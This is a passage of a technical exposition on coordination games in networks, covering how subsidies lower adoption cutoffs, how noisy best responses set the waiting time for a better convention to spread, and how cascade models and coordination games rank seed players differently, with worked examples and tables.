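A small subsidy to one member of a coordination set raises that member's v_i and lowers the cutoff by the same amount whichever member receives it. In a star, everyone belongs to one coordination set, so subsidising an outer player works as well as subsidising the centre. More generally, if players differ only in their links, the whole network is one coordination set when no part of it has a higher average number of links than the whole. The eleven-player network with a bridge between two groups meets this condition, so a small subsidy has the same effect on adoption whichever player receives it, even though the bridge could be the key player in the effort game.

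Subsidies do not affect other coordination sets. Suppose five players are all linked to one another, three others form a triangle, and one link joins the two groups. Let φ be 1 and every v_i be −3. The five have 10 links among themselves, so their cutoff is (15 − 10)/5 = 1. The triangle has three internal links and one link to the group of five, so its cutoff is (9 − 4)/3, or about 1.67.

If θ is 1.6, the five adopt and the members of the triangle do not. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.2 to any member of the triangle lowers its cutoff below 1.6, and all three adopt. The same subsidy to one of the five adds no adopters. This is true even of the player linked to the triangle, who has the most links in the network, because the triangle's members already expect that player to adopt.

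A cautious planner would have to spend much more. At θ = 1.6, a player who adopts alone is 1.4 units short, so nobody adopting is also an equilibrium when everyone knows θ exactly. To rule it out, the planner has to pay one of the five players 1.4 and a second 0.4, after which the other three adopt. The planner then has to pay two members of the triangle 0.4 each so that the third adopts. The total is just over 2.6, or 13 times the subsidy that is enough in the global game.

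The global game selects the outcome with the highest potential. Potential here is the sum of v_i + θ over the adopters, plus φ for each link between two adopters. Without a subsidy, the potential is 3 if only the five adopt, 2.8 if all eight do, and 0 if nobody does. Chan (2025), in *Weight-Ranked Divide-and-Conquer Contracts*, studies a large class of contracting problems with a similar structure. He finds that one scheme is optimal under every assumption that is more pessimistic than assuming the group maximises potential. The scheme wins players over in order, starting with one who accepts regardless of what the others do. In these problems, a moderately cautious planner should therefore offer the same contracts as a fully cautious one.

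The best coordination set to subsidise depends on the planner's goal. Leister and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a planner who wants to maximise adoption should target the set with the highest cutoff, whereas one who wants to maximise total welfare, including the benefits adopters bring to their neighbours, should target the set with the lowest.

Position matters again for removals. Suppose all values of θ in the relevant range are equally likely. Each link lowers exactly one set's cutoff, so the expected number of adopters depends on the total number of links in the network. If the v_i are equal, the key player is the one with the most links. In the eleven-player network, this is one of the four players linked to the bridge, not the bridge itself.

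### Noisy best responses and the speed of spread

Occasional mistakes can also move a group from one equilibrium to another. In the usual model, players revise one at a time and choose each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff). A larger β means fewer mistakes. When influence is symmetric, the long-run probability of a joint action is proportional to e^(βΦ), where Φ is its potential. If mistakes are rare, the group therefore spends almost all its time at the joint action with the highest potential.

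In the game that Ye and colleagues consider, matching a neighbour gives a payoff of 1 at −1 and 1 + α at +1, so everyone playing +1 has the highest potential if α is above zero. The better convention therefore eventually takes over without any help, but this can take far too long to be useful. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The Spread of Innovations in Social Networks*, studied how the waiting time depends on the network. When mistakes are rare, the waiting time grows roughly as e^(β × barrier), where the barrier is the smallest drop in potential that the group must go through to get from all −1 to all +1.

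Suppose α is 1 and each player's payoff is an average over their neighbours. In a ring, the first player to switch to +1 gives up a payoff of 1. Each neighbour then earns 1 from +1 and 0.5 from −1, so +1 spreads around the ring through best responses, and the barrier is 1 for a ring of any length.

If everyone is linked to everyone else, +1 is better for a player only once more than a third of the others have chosen it. Every switch to +1 before then is a mistake, so the number of mistakes needed to overcome this barrier grows with the size of the group.

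| Number of players | Barrier in a ring | Barrier if everyone is linked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 17 |

An epidemic, by contrast, spreads faster when people have more links. In a ring of 100 people, an infection that starts with one person needs 50 steps to reach the opposite side, but if everyone is linked to everyone else, it can reach anyone in one step. Montanari and Saberi found the same contrast more generally, with innovations spreading much more slowly in well-connected networks with many long-range links than in networks based on geographic proximity. Links that carry an infection to new places also expose early adopters to many people who still follow the old convention.

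A similar result holds when players don't make mistakes. Morris studied when best responses can spread an action from a finite group to an entire infinite network. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) recounts that this contagion is easier when the number of people within *k* steps of a person grows slowly with *k*.

These differences depend on how much better the new convention is. When 20 players are all linked and α is above 17, matching one adopter gives a higher payoff than matching the other 18 neighbours, so a single adopter is enough for everyone else to adopt. A high rate of mistakes also shortens the wait.

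### What this does to seed rankings

A cascade model and a coordination game can rank seeds in opposite orders. Suppose a town has two separate groups of 20 people, one linked in a ring and the other fully linked. In the independent cascade model, each link has a 30% chance of passing on the behaviour. In the game, α is 1, the analyst holds the seed at +1, and the others play best responses without mistakes.

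| Where the seed is | Expected adopters in the cascade model | Adopters in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.9 | 20 |
| Fully linked group | almost 20 | 1 |

In the cascade model, the fully linked group is the better place for a seed because a seed there has 19 chances to recruit someone directly, and each recruit then has many chances too. In the game, those links keep everyone at −1. An analyst would have to hold seven people in that group before the others followed.

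The same problem arises when placing several seeds. With two fully linked groups of 20 and seven seeds, the cascade model's greedy rule would put a seed in each group early on, because a second seed in the same group adds almost nothing. In the game, putting all seven seeds in one group brings in all 20 of its members, while spreading them across both wins no followers, as with the ten committees.

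If players sometimes make mistakes, fewer seeds also help, because they shorten the wait for others to switch. In a fully linked group of 20, holding one player at +1 lowers the remaining barrier from 3.7 to 2.7, and holding a second lowers it to 1.8. An analyst could rank seeds by how much they lower the barrier. This would distinguish between candidates even when none would make anyone else switch immediately. The barrier is easy to calculate in this group because its members are interchangeable. In an irregular network, the barrier can depend on the order in which players switch, and a hundred players can switch in more than 10^157 orders.
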